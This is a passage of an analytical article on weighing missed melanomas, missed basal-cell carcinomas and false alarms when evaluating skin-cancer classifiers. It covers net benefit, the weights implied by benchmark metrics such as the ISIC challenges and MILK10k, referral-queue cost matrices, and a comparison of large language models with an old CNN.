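A classifier that is calibrated in one clinic can be badly wrong in another where melanoma is rarer. Elkan derives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of melanoma divided by the probability of anything else). Multiply the lesion's odds by the odds of melanoma in the new clinic, and divide by the odds in the old one. Suppose that 16% of lesions were melanomas where the developers trained the classifier, but only 2% are where doctors use it. For a lesion that scores 10%,

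new odds = (10 ÷ 90) × (2 ÷ 98) ÷ (16 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.012

which is a probability of about 1.2%. The lesion drops from well above the 3.2% threshold to well below it.

The correction is exact only if melanomas and other lesions each look the same in both clinics. That is doubtful when one clinic sees any lesion that worries a family doctor and the other sees only lesions that a dermatologist has selected for biopsy.

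### The cost of classifiers A and B

The same costs can score a classifier after the event. Adding up the false alarms and missed cancers of classifiers A and B gives total costs of

A: 180 + 4b + 6m

B: 180 + 16b + 2m

As before, B does better when m is more than 3b. With m = 30 and b = 3, the total harm is 372 for A and 288 for B.

Both classifiers can also be compared with using none. Flagging everything produces 900 false alarms, for a total harm of 900. Flagging nothing misses all 20 melanomas and all 80 BCCs, for a total harm of 840. Both classifiers do much better than that with these weights, but not with all weights. If b stays at 3, flagging everything does less harm than using A once m rises above 118, and less than using B once m rises above 336. Someone who believes that a missed melanoma does as much harm as 700 clinic visits should therefore reject both classifiers and want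 every patient seen, if there are enough dermatologists. At the other extreme, someone who gives no weight to BCC and sets m below 10 would do better to flag nothing than to use B.

Comparing A and B doesn't show how to weigh a miss against a false alarm, because both raise the same number of false alarms. That question arises when someone moves the threshold of a single classifier. Suppose a lower threshold for B would find one of its two missed melanomas but raise 45 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if m is more than 45, so at m = 30 it is not. But if the lower threshold also catches six of the missed BCCs, the gain is m + 6b = 48, and the change is just worthwhile. A melanoma-only test would count those six BCCs as further false alarms, 51 in all, so the change would look even worse than if it had caught no BCCs.

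With m = 30, lowering the melanoma threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra melanoma caught brings fewer than 30 extra false alarms. If the probabilities are calibrated, this stops being true at a threshold of 1 in 31, as derived above.

### Net benefit

In 1884, when meteorologists were arguing about how to grade tornado forecasts, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published a score of this kind in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a two-page note in *Science*. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* gives the formula, which adds a profit for each true positive, subtracts a loss for each false positive, and divides the total by the number of predictions.

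In medicine, the same idea came from work on treatment decisions. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds from the risks and benefits of testing and treating. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. A triage classifier works at the lower threshold, since a flag leads to an examination or a biopsy, not straight to treatment. Elkan's paper later became the standard account of the rule in machine learning.

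Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin turned it into a practical way to compare prediction models in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). A full decision analysis often needs extra data on what happens to patients, and they wanted a method that required only the data set used to test the model. Their score is

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

where N is the number of patients and t is the decision threshold. Since t = 1 ÷ (1 + m), the last factor equals 1 ÷ m. A false alarm therefore takes away one m-th of the credit for finding a cancer. Vickers and colleagues liken this to an exchange rate, which converts false positives into the currency of true positives.

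A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, along with the results of flagging everything and flagging nothing. People who disagree about m can each read the graph at their own threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

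Net benefit is expected cost in another form. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) contains a proof which, with a false alarm costing 1, comes to

net benefit = share of patients with cancer − expected cost ÷ m

On the same patients and with the same m, the classifier with the lowest expected cost therefore always has the highest net benefit.

The usual formula has only one kind of true positive. To include BCC, we can give a caught BCC a credit of b ÷ m:

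net benefit = (melanomas found + (b ÷ m) × BCCs found − false alarms ÷ m) ÷ N

With m = 30 and b = 3, ten BCCs count as much as one melanoma. Per 1,000 lesions, A scores 14 + 7.6 − 6 = 15.6, and B scores 18 + 6.4 − 6 = 18.4. Using B is as good as finding 18.4 melanomas with no false alarms. The table compares this scoring method with two ways of forcing the three conditions into the usual formula, all with m = 30. Flagging nothing scores zero in every row.

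| Treatment of BCC | A | B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged BCC is a false alarm | 5.5 | 9.9 | −12.7 |
| A BCC counts as much as a melanoma | 84 | 76 | 70 |
| A BCC counts a tenth as much | 15.6 | 18.4 | −2 |

A scores best only when the two cancers count equally. That row also makes flagging everything look attractive, because it counts each missed BCC as heavily as 30 false alarms.

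Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, describe another method for conditions with several grades, using dehydration in patients with diarrhoea in Bangladesh as their example. They use thresholds of 5% to 15% for severe dehydration and 60% to 80% for any dehydration. They calculate a net benefit for each and divide it by the highest value it could reach. They then take a weighted average in which severe cases count about twice as much.

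This is convenient for combining thresholds that are far apart, but the weights do not measure harm per patient. If we gave melanoma twice the weight of BCC in the invented example, finding all 20 melanomas would earn twice the credit of finding all 80 BCCs, so each melanoma would count as much as eight BCCs. In a clinic with equal numbers of the two cancers, each melanoma would count as much as two BCCs. The credit b ÷ m, by contrast, stays the same wherever the classifier is used.

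For readers who prefer a score between 0 and 1, *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted accuracy, which counts each case in proportion to how bad it is to get it wrong. In the paper's example, 20 of 100 cases are positive and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A classifier that always answers "negative" has an ordinary accuracy of 80%, while a more useful one that finds 15 of the 20 positives has 65%. Their weighted accuracies are about 30% and 71%. The same method works with three conditions and gives A 78.6% and B 83.4%.

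### Net benefit in a melanoma study

PROVE-AI, a study at a New York cancer centre, shows how net benefit works with real patients. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested ADAE, an algorithm that had beaten more than 3,000 other entries in a 2020 competition to recognise melanoma. ADAE is now old, but the team's scoring method is still instructive.

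The team enrolled 603 lesions that dermatologists wanted to biopsy to rule out melanoma. Biopsies showed that 95 were melanomas, just over half of them in situ. The team had fixed ADAE's cut-off in advance, at the level that found 95% of the melanomas in the competition's test images. In the clinic it found 92 of the 95, a sensitivity of 96.8%, with a specificity of 37.4%. Results at other cut-offs show that finding each extra melanoma brings a growing number of false alarms.

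| Intended sensitivity | Melanomas found (of 95) | Other lesions flagged (of 508) | Extra flags per extra melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 73 | 131 | – |
| 90% | 85 | 207 | 6 |
| 95% | 92 | 318 | 16 |
| 100% | 95 | 500 | 61 |

Every false alarm in this setting means a biopsy, so the middle estimate of m is 15. At that value, the 90% and 95% cut-offs are almost equally good. At m = 30, the 95% cut-off is clearly the best of the four. The 100% cut-off is worth using only if m is above 61, and it would spare just eight people a biopsy. The figure of 61 is very rough because it depends on three melanomas.

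Marchetti and colleagues calculated net benefit for the dermatologists rather than for ADAE itself. After seeing ADAE's score, the dermatologists recorded what they would now do, although every patient had the biopsy anyway. The researchers considered thresholds from 2%, where one missed melanoma counts as much as 49 needless biopsies, to 20%, where it counts as much as 4. Vickers and colleagues think thresholds below 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for prostate biopsy but might be plausible for skin biopsy, which is much less risky and invasive.

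At a threshold of 5%, missing one melanoma is as bad as 19 needless biopsies. Marchetti and colleagues report that, at this threshold, the dermatologists' new decisions were equivalent to avoiding 15 to 20 unnecessary biopsies per 100 lesions without missing any melanomas. This is a net figure, because the dermatologists would have left four melanomas without a biopsy while sparing 171 lesions that were not melanoma. Subtracting 19 biopsies for each of the four melanomas, or 76 in total, leaves 95, which is about 16 per 100 lesions.

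The dermatologists' decisions stop being better than a biopsy for everyone when m reaches about 43 (171 divided by 4), a little lower than the 50 that Marchetti and colleagues give. Whether an average m suits these four melanomas is debatable. All four were invasive, which suggests a higher value. But the dermatologists would have sent one for short-term monitoring and another for a skin-patch test, so they might soon have found those two.

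### The cancers that PROVE-AI left out

Twenty-two of the lesions in PROVE-AI were keratinocyte carcinomas (nine BCCs and 13 SCCs in situ). Marchetti and colleagues excluded them from the net-benefit analysis because the benefits and harms of biopsying them differ from those for melanoma or benign lesions. Excluding them is more sensible than treating them as harmless. But they remained in the specificity calculation, where they counted as false positives because ADAE had flagged all 22. Without them, its specificity would have been 39.1% instead of 37.4%.

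The exclusion did not affect the comparison with a biopsy for everyone, because the dermatologists still wanted to biopsy all 22 after seeing ADAE's scores. It could matter a great deal in a comparison between two classifiers, for example if a revised ADAE flagged none of the 22 carcinomas but handled every other lesion as before.

The revised version looks better as a melanoma test, because it has 22 fewer false positives and its specificity rises to 41.7%. If the 22 lesions are excluded, the two versions are tied. Under a three-condition cost matrix, the revised version is worse by 22b. With m = 30 and, for simplicity, b = 3 for both kinds of carcinoma, the original's total is 386, made up of 90 for three missed melanomas and 296 for false alarms. The revised version's total is 66 higher, at 452, and the total for biopsying everything is 486. Leaving those 22 carcinomas alone would remove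 about two-thirds of ADAE's advantage over biopsying everything.

### Recent studies

Decision curves still seem to be rare in research on skin-cancer AI. The closest recent example, *Challenges for Opticians in Evaluating Small Pigmented Choroidal Lesions*, concerns melanoma inside the eye. It compares opticians and optometrists with a deep-learning program called MelAInoma, and reports a higher net benefit for the program at every threshold from 10% to 90%. Most of that range is irrelevant. A 90% threshold, for example, would make sense only to someone who thought one needless referral was as bad as nine missed melanomas. At 10%, the most realistic threshold reported, the net benefit was 0.2 for the program and 0.1 for the opticians.

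Most studies of skin lesions report sensitivity and specificity and leave readers to weigh one against the other. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (2026) pools these results from studies that enrolled patients as they came in. According to HealthDay's *AI Achieves Comparable Melanoma Diagnostics to Dermatologists* (2026), it covers 11 studies with more than 2,500 patients and finds that AI does about as well as dermatologists. HealthDay gives the dermatologists' sensitivity as 78.6% and their specificity as 75.2%. The ASCO Post's *AI Shows Dermatologist-Level Accuracy in Melanoma Diagnosis but Needs Validation* adds that many of the studies used only two diagnostic categories, too few to reflect the complexity of real clinics.

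Whether 78.6% and 75.2% are good enough depends on m. In a clinic where 16% of suspicious lesions are melanomas, as in PROVE-AI, decisions this accurate are better than biopsying every suspicious lesion only if m is below about 18.

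## What weights do today's benchmark metrics already contain?

Benchmarks for skin-lesion classifiers seldom specify values for m or b, but their scores imply relative weights because each score combines different kinds of error. We can find these weights by calculating how many false alarms would lower the score as much as one missed melanoma. Lombardo and colleagues warn that common metrics set these weights in an uncontrolled way, and that changing the metric often changes which classifier ranks first.

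The best-known benchmarks come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of universities, hospitals and companies. ISIC keeps a public archive of more than 500,000 skin images and has run contests for programmers since 2016. The contests' ranking metrics have changed several times, and so have the implied weights for different errors.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

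Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so m and b are both 1. Classifier A therefore beat classifier B on accuracy in the invented example, by 81.0% to 80.2%.

Balanced accuracy takes the share of each class that the classifier gets right and averages those shares. If we treat any flag as the right answer for a cancer, the result is

A: (70% + 95% + 80%) ÷ 3 = 81.7%

B: (90% + 80% + 80%) ÷ 3 = 83.3%

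and B wins. Each melanoma is one of 20, each BCC one of 80 and each benign lesion one of 900, so a missed melanoma lowers the score as much as 4 missed BCCs or 45 false alarms. The 45 is close to the middle estimate of harm, which was about 38. But b comes out at 11, when the middle estimate was about 2.

The first figure is close only by luck, because these weights depend on the sample and have nothing to do with harm. If the test set had 40 melanomas instead of 20, a missed melanoma would count as only 22.5 false alarms. The weights also depend on how the scorer groups the lesions. If melanoma and BCC are merged into one class of 100 cancers, any missed cancer counts as 9 false alarms, and A wins by 85% to 81%.

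In real test sets, a missed BCC can even count for more than a missed melanoma. *MelanomaNet* (2025) describes a classifier tested on 3,800 images from ISIC's 2019 collection, including 679 melanomas but only 499 BCCs. Under balanced accuracy, missing a BCC therefore lowers the score 1.4 times as much as missing a melanoma. The set also had 1,931 moles, so a missed melanoma counts for less than three mislabelled moles. If the choice is between melanoma and mole, this implies labelling a lesion melanoma when the probability of melanoma is above 26%. In the invented clinic, where melanoma is much rarer, the same metric implies a threshold of 2.2%.

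The smallest class in that test set was dermatofibroma, a harmless firm lump, with 36 images. The classifier recognised 31 of them and 506 of the 679 melanomas. Recognising the other five dermatofibromas would raise its balanced accuracy as much as recognising 94 more melanomas.

Giving every diagnosis the same weight keeps a program from scoring well just by guessing the most common one. About half of the images in the 2019 collection are moles, so a program that called everything a mole would have an accuracy of about 50%, but a balanced accuracy of only 12.5% over the eight diagnoses. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) uses balanced accuracy and macro F1 as its main measures because they give equal importance to all classes. But this also means that a patient whose diagnosis is rare in the test set counts for more than a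 patient with a common one, however mild the rare disease is.

### Macro F1

F1 measures how well a classifier handles one diagnosis. It combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of lesions with a given label that really have the disease. If TP stands for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for misses,

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

FP and FN have the same place in the formula, which suggests that a miss and a false alarm cost the same. A miss in fact costs somewhat more, because turning it into a find also raises TP. For small changes, one miss costs as much as

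(2 − F1) ÷ F1

false alarms. This is 5.7 when F1 is 0.3, 3 when it is 0.5 and 1.5 when it is 0.8, so a miss counts for less as the classifier gets better. A missed melanoma would count as 30 false alarms only if the classifier's F1 for melanoma were about 0.065, which is far too low for any useful program.

The same ratio, m, gives a decision threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + m). The threshold that maximises F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. A program whose best F1 for melanoma is 0.5 reaches it by flagging lesions with at least a 25% chance of melanoma. At m = 30, the threshold is 3.2%.

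Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the diagnoses. If A and B correctly name every cancer they flag, A scores 0.5773 and B scores 0.5771. B finds four more melanomas and A finds twelve more BCCs, so their nearly equal scores imply that one melanoma is worth about three BCCs. Starting from A's results, one missed melanoma lowers macro F1 about as much as seven basal-cell false alarms.

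| Score | Missed BCCs per missed melanoma | Basal-cell false alarms per missed melanoma | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | A |
| Balanced accuracy, cancers merged | 1 | 9 | A |
| Macro F1 | about 3 | about 7 | A, barely |
| Balanced accuracy, three classes | 4 | 45 | B |
| Middle estimates of harm | 20 | about 38 | B |

### AUC and the H-measure

Accuracy and F1 need a fixed cut-off, but AUC, the chance that a random cancer outscores a random benign lesion, does not. The statistician David Hand argued that AUC still implies a weighting of costs. It can be rewritten as an average of expected costs over many cost ratios, with the most weight on ratios whose thresholds lie where the classifier's own scores cluster. As Lombardo and colleagues put it, AUC corresponds to a cost distribution that varies from one classifier to the next.

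Suppose two calibrated classifiers score the same lesions. The first gives most of them a cancer probability near 10%, and the second gives most a probability near 2%. At a threshold of 10%, a missed cancer counts as 9 times as bad as a false alarm (m = 9), and at 2% it counts as 49 times as bad (m = 49). AUC therefore scores the first classifier mainly with a ratio near 9 and the second mainly with a ratio near 49, but the harm of a missed cancer cannot depend on which classifier is being tested. This objection does not apply if AUC is read only as a ranking probability, but then AUC does not show which classifier would do less harm in a clinic.

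Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses one spread of cost ratios for every classifier. It describes each ratio by

c = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which equals 1 ÷ (1 + m), the decision threshold. The scorer chooses how much weight each value of c should have and averages the classifier's cost over all of them. Dividing by the highest possible cost, averaged in the same way, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score on which higher is better.

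For scorers who know nothing about the costs, the suggested weighting is a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at c = ½. It would be a poor choice for skin cancer, because half of its weight goes to cost ratios at which a false alarm is worse than a missed cancer, and only 0.3% goes to ratios above 30. If a scorer instead used a distribution from, say, m = 5 to m = 100, the H-measure would be a reasonable way to handle disagreement about m. Lombardo and colleagues propose a similar measure that averages their weighted accuracy over a range of weights.

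### What the ISIC challenges rewarded

ISIC has used five ranking metrics since 2016.

| Challenge | Task | Ranked by | Organisers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Melanoma or not | Average precision | not stated |
| 2017 | Melanoma or not; seborrhoeic keratosis or not | AUC for each, and their average | not stated |
| 2018 | Seven diagnoses | Balanced accuracy | Naming the disease is more ambitious than deciding on a biopsy |
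| 2019 | Nine diagnoses | Balanced accuracy | Same as 2018 |
| 2020 | Melanoma or not | AUC | Unaffected by how rare melanoma is; covers many useful thresholds |
| 2024 | Any skin cancer or not | Partial AUC above 80% sensitivity | Clinics need few missed cancers |
| MILK10k, 2025 | Eleven diagnoses | Macro F1 | Treats all diagnoses equally |

None of the stated reasons concerns how harmful different cancers are. In 2017, ISIC offered a prize for the best average of two AUCs, one for melanoma and one for seborrhoeic keratosis, so identifying a harmless growth counted as much as identifying melanoma. The organisers also reported specificity at sensitivities of 82%, 89% and 95%. These figures are closer to a clinic's concerns, but they did not affect the ranking.

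ISIC explained that it made the 2018 change because earlier contests had focused on whether to biopsy, while naming the disease was closer to how people assess dermatologists. Equal weight for each diagnosis makes more sense for naming the disease than for triage. The organisers also computed the partial AUC between 80% and 100% sensitivity for melanoma alone, as a secondary metric. When partial AUC became the ranking metric in 2024, it applied to all skin cancers together.

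ISIC (2019) kept balanced accuracy and added a ninth class, "none of the others", for lesions unlike anything in the training images. A reply in the ISIC forum, under *What is the Evaluation Metric for the competition?*, confirmed that this class would count the same as every other. Melanoma and this catch-all class therefore each made up one-ninth of the score.

In 2020 the contest returned to melanoma alone. In its design document, ISIC defended AUC by arguing that it does not depend on class balance and that many thresholds are clinically relevant. Both points are true, but AUC also includes thresholds that no clinic would use, such as those at which a classifier misses half of the melanomas. The organisers used sensitivity to break ties, which would seldom matter when scores run to several decimal places.

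ISIC still uses these older metrics on its live leaderboards for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 tasks. The leading entry on the 2020 board has an AUC of 0.949.

### An early argument for high sensitivity

The first challenge's metric soon drew criticism. ISIC (2016) had listed specificity at 99% sensitivity among the measures it would report, but based the awards on average precision alone. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, from finding no melanomas to finding all of them.

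Møllersen, Zortea and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*, ranked the same entries by five measures. The test set had 379 images, 75 of them melanomas, and 25 teams had entered the fully automatic part. The official winner ranked third by AUC, eleventh by specificity at 95% sensitivity, and fifteenth by specificity at 98% sensitivity. Another entry ranked first at both sensitivity levels but eleventh by average precision.

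Møllersen and colleagues argued that calling a melanoma benign is far more harmful than the reverse error, but that average precision weighs the two alike. They wanted challenges to rank entries by a measure restricted to high sensitivity. Their own entry in the contest, a program called Nevus Doctor, did badly on every measure, so this change would not have made them winners.

Specificity at a fixed sensitivity implies an odd set of weights. At 95% sensitivity, a classifier may miss three of the 75 melanomas without penalty, and its score then depends only on false alarms. A fourth miss is not allowed, however many biopsies it would spare. This rule is easy to understand and needs no agreed value of m, which may explain its appeal to doctors and regulators. But it does not establish whether 95% is the right sensitivity to require, which depends on m.

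Rankings at very high sensitivity are also fragile. Møllersen and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the entries at 99% sensitivity can be somewhat arbitrary, because in this test set it means missing a single melanoma.

### MILK10k

The *MILK10k Benchmark* is ISIC's current test for naming diagnoses. Each case has a close-up photograph, a magnified image, and information such as age, sex and lesion site. According to *MILK10k* (2025), the training set contains 5,240 cases from five centres, 95.7% of them diagnosed by biopsy or excision. Entrants score each of 479 test lesions from 0 to 1 for each of eleven diagnoses, and the organisers rank the entries by macro F1.

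Melanoma, including melanoma in situ, counts for one eleventh of the score, the same as dermatofibroma. Six of the eleven classes are not cancerous, including moles, blood-vessel growths and inflamed skin, and they make up 55% of the score. A program is allowed to give a lesion no diagnosis, so it could leave every melanoma unlabelled, get everything else right and still score 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91.

The weight of a single lesion also depends on how many lesions share its diagnosis. In *JI-ADF*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on MILK10k images that included 2,017 BCCs, 360 melanomas and 42 dermatofibromas. If the test set has a similar mix and a program handles each class equally well, missing one dermatofibroma lowers the score as much as missing about nine melanomas, and missing one melanoma lowers it as much as missing five or six BCCs. The score rightly gives a melanoma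 more weight than a BCC, but only because the centres collected so many more BCCs.

The benchmark counts a score of 0.5 or more as a positive answer and anything lower as a negative one. For a calibrated program, this amounts to m = 1, which weights a miss and a false alarm equally. Any dermatologist would want to biopsy a lesion with a 40% chance of being a melanoma, a 35% chance of being a mole and a 25% chance of being a keratosis. But every score falls below 0.5, so the program gives no positive answer and gets no credit, even if the lesion is a melanoma.

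Entrants can get round the fixed cut-off by rescaling their scores before submitting them. For the 2018 challenge, ISIC gave a formula for this and suggested placing 0.5 at the point where the entrant expected 89% sensitivity. On MILK10k, however, an entrant who wants to win will place 0.5 where F1 is highest. For a program whose best F1 for melanoma is about 0.5, that cut-off is still about eight times as high as m = 30 implies.

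On MILK10k, Nguyen and colleagues' program had an accuracy of 93.0% but a macro F1 of 0.505 and an average sensitivity of 53.6%. The accuracy appears to be an average over eleven yes-or-no answers for each lesion, ten of which should be "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score 90.9%. Three of the eight rival methods in their comparison score below that, although all three recognise some diseases.

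Macro F1 is the better of the two for this task, since the program that always outputs "no" would score zero on it. But a clinic can't work out from either number how many melanomas the classifier would catch. An average sensitivity of 53.6% over eleven diagnoses is compatible with almost any sensitivity for melanoma.

### ISIC 2024

For its 2024 triage challenge, ISIC wanted programs that could work with images of roughly smartphone quality, so that a tool in primary care or at home might prompt someone to see a dermatologist (ISIC, 2024). The images were small crops from three-dimensional photographs of the whole body. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for 4,998 official submissions from 2,739 teams.

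The final ranking used 370,704 lesions from 935 patients. Only 342 of the lesions were cancers, and the metric treated them all as one class, whether they were BCCs (190), melanomas (99, of which 55 were in situ) or squamous-cell carcinomas (53).

Partial AUC above 80% sensitivity ranges from 0 to 0.2. Dividing it by 0.2 gives the classifier's average specificity as its sensitivity goes from 80% to 100%, so the winning score of 0.1726 means an average specificity of 86.3%. This is also the share of non-cancerous lesions that scored lower than a given cancer, averaged over the fifth of the cancers with the lowest scores, here about 68. The 274 cancers with higher scores have no further effect.

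This gives missed cancers a very large weight. If a program scores one cancer below every harmless lesion, it loses about as much as if it had placed 5,400 more harmless lesions above all 68 of the hardest cancers. Like the weights in balanced accuracy, the figure comes from the sizes of the groups. It is far above 700, the highest earlier estimate of m, but that estimate assumed that each false alarm leads to a clinic visit. A false alarm does much less harm if a dermatologist only has to glance at a lesion on a patient who is already in the room.

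The metric gives melanoma no extra weight over BCC. At a cut-off that finds 80% of the 342 cancers, a classifier may miss 68, and in principle all 68 could be melanomas. It would then have found only 31 of the 99 melanomas and could have missed all 44 invasive ones. Another classifier could find every melanoma and miss 68 BCCs instead. The two would get the same score if they ranked their 68 lowest-scoring cancers equally far down among the harmless lesions.

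Weighting sensitivity would narrow this gap. If each melanoma counted as much as ten other cancers, a classifier with a weighted sensitivity of 80% could miss at most 24 of the 99 melanomas. The organisers already had the data to compute this, but they would have needed to justify the weight of ten.

Precancers also have an implied weight. The dermatologists among the organisers agreed to count actinic keratoses, and pigmented lesions that pathologists could not clearly classify, as negatives. Kurtansky and colleagues found no statistical difference between the risk scores of actinic keratoses and those of squamous-cell carcinomas, so the metric penalised programs for flagging the keratoses but rewarded them for flagging the carcinomas. Only 35 of the more than 370,000 negatives were biopsied keratoses, so this can hardly have changed the ranking.

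The winning entry detected melanoma almost as well as it detected skin cancer overall. When Kurtansky and colleagues scored the entries on melanoma detection, the winner's partial AUC was 0.169, compared with 0.173 for all cancers, though other entries did better on melanoma.

| Measure | Winner | Best of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Partial AUC, any cancer | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Partial AUC, melanoma | 0.169 | 0.176 |
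| Lesions examined per cancer found, at 80% sensitivity | 51 | 42 |
| Lesions examined per melanoma found, at 80% sensitivity | 212 | 126 |

The numbers of lesions in the last row differ far more than the scores of 0.169 and 0.176 do. To find 79 of the 99 melanomas, a dermatologist would have to examine about 18 lesions per patient with the winning program and about 11 with the best submission. The winner needed two-thirds more examinations than the best submission for melanoma, but only about a fifth more for cancer in general.

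One possible explanation is that the melanoma scores count a flagged BCC as a false alarm, as the melanoma-only test did with classifier A. That effect is tiny here, because the winner flags nearly 17,000 lesions at 80% melanoma sensitivity, and only 243 lesions in the whole set were cancers other than melanoma.

Luck is a better explanation for part of the gap. After the contest, Kurtansky and colleagues picked the best result for each measure from nearly 5,000 submissions, so the 0.176 and the 126 may belong to different programs. With so many entries and only 99 melanomas, some program was bound to do unusually well on these patients by chance. It would be fairer to pick the best melanoma detector using the separate set of patients behind the contest's provisional scores, which included 46 melanomas, and then measure its performance on the final set.

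## Does the cost depend on the diagnosis named or on what is done next?

In the cost matrix for two decisions, a melanoma flagged as basal-cell carcinoma (BCC) counted as a complete success because the patient still reaches a doctor. How generous that is depends on how soon the clinic biopsies suspected BCCs. The wrong diagnosis does almost no harm if a dermatologist biopsies every flagged lesion within a few weeks, since the pathologist will correct it. But if the clinic puts suspected BCCs in a slower queue, the melanoma has months to grow.

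Treatment without a biopsy is worse still, and could do at least as much harm as missing the melanoma. Doctors sometimes treat thin BCCs with a cream, freezing or light therapy, and don't always take a biopsy first. A melanoma treated this way may fade on the surface while cells survive underneath, and neither the patient nor the doctor has a reason to keep looking.

### Which cancers go in the fast queue

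In England, the slower queue for BCC is official policy. *Skin cancer referral guidelines*, from the British cancer charity Macmillan, summarises NICE's guidance for family doctors. A doctor should urgently refer a pigmented lesion that looks like melanoma through a magnifying lens or scores at least three points on a checklist. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 millimetres or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each.

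For a suspected squamous-cell carcinoma (SCC), the doctor should "consider" an urgent referral, which is a weaker instruction. For a suspected BCC, the doctor should consider a routine referral, and an urgent one only if the tumour's site or size makes delay risky. NICE's *Quality statement 2* similarly calls for an urgent assessment, with an answer within 28 days, for people with suspected melanoma, SCC or a rare skin cancer, and does not list BCC.

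The checklist is for pigmented lesions, so it is little help with a pale melanoma. NICE covers some of these by asking doctors to consider urgent referral for any lesion that suggests nodular melanoma, whether or not it has pigment. But Macmillan lists waxy or pearly nodules as a sign of BCC. A doctor may therefore refer a pale, lumpy melanoma urgently or routinely, depending on which disease they think of first.

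In July 2024, according to NICE, dermatology had a backlog of 441,000 appointments, and only 63% of appointments took place within the 18-week target. Skin Analytics, the maker of DERM, told NICE that a third of melanomas and SCCs are mistakenly sent to routine clinics, where patients may wait up to a year. The company has an interest in that figure being high, but even a much lower one would mean that many patients with dangerous cancers are in the routine queue because their cancer was mistaken for something milder.

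### A cost matrix with three actions

To score these delays, we need a matrix whose columns are actions. The figures below use the earlier scale, on which a false alarm counts as 1, a missed melanoma as 30 and a missed BCC as 3.

| True condition | Discharge | Routine referral | Urgent referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 4 to 15 | 0 |
| BCC | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Benign | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The range for melanoma comes from the earlier estimates of the effect of delay. The chance that a melanoma moves up a stage is about 4% in three months, 15% in a year and 30% after a miss. Waiting three more months therefore does roughly an eighth as much harm as a miss, and waiting another year does half as much. The 0.5 is an invented figure for the harm of taking an urgent appointment from someone who needs it more.

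Suppose a lesion has a 60% chance of being BCC, a 15% chance of being melanoma and a 25% chance of being benign. Anyone asked to name it should answer BCC. But if a routine referral adds three months, the expected costs are

discharge: 30 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.60 = 6.3

routine: 4 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.85

urgent: 0.5 × 0.60 + 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.68

The patient should go in the urgent queue even though BCC is four times as likely as melanoma. The case for urgent referral is much stronger if the routine wait is a year, because the cost of a routine referral then rises to 2.5.

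The length of the queue also affects when a routine referral is the best choice. For a lesion that is either melanoma or benign, with three extra months of waiting, the best choice is discharge when the chance of melanoma is below 3.7%, a routine referral between 3.7% and 11%, and an urgent referral above 11%. With an extra year, a routine referral is never the best choice, and the doctor should discharge the patient if the chance is below 4.8% and refer urgently if it is above. A developer cannot build the right rule into a classifier without knowing how long patients wait, which differs between hospitals.

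### Lynch's test of three models

A test by the dermatologist Magnus Lynch shows how much this matters for real classifiers. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) used 200 lesions to compare two of the most capable general AI models of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with Inception v3, a small image-recognition network that Google first published in 2015. Lynch had fine-tuned Inception for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images. For each lesion, every model received a close-up photograph and a magnified image, and chose from six diagnoses. Biopsies had already established the correct diagnoses.

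| Correctly named | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (30) | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| BCC (25) | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| SCC (25) | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (20) | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole (50) | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (50) | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All lesions (200) | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The old network is much better at naming the diagnosis. Its training images came from the same public archive as the test lesions, which gave it some advantage, although Lynch removed every other photograph of the same lesions and patients. With only 30 melanomas, the difference between 8 and 13 could easily be chance.

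The models' wrong answers differ much more. GPT-6 Astra called 75 lesions BCC when only 25 were, and 14 of the 75 were melanomas. One of these was a thin invasive melanoma with very little pigment, which Astra called BCC with 95% confidence. Inception mostly erred toward harmless diagnoses. Of the 17 melanomas it got wrong, it called eight of them moles and six seborrhoeic keratoses.

If a clinic refers to a doctor every lesion that a model labels as cancer or precancer, it would refer at least 22 of the 30 melanomas using Astra's labels but only 16 using Inception's, even though Astra labeled the fewest melanomas correctly and Inception the most. MILK10k, the benchmark from which Lynch drew the lesions, would give Astra no credit for the 14 melanomas it called BCC.

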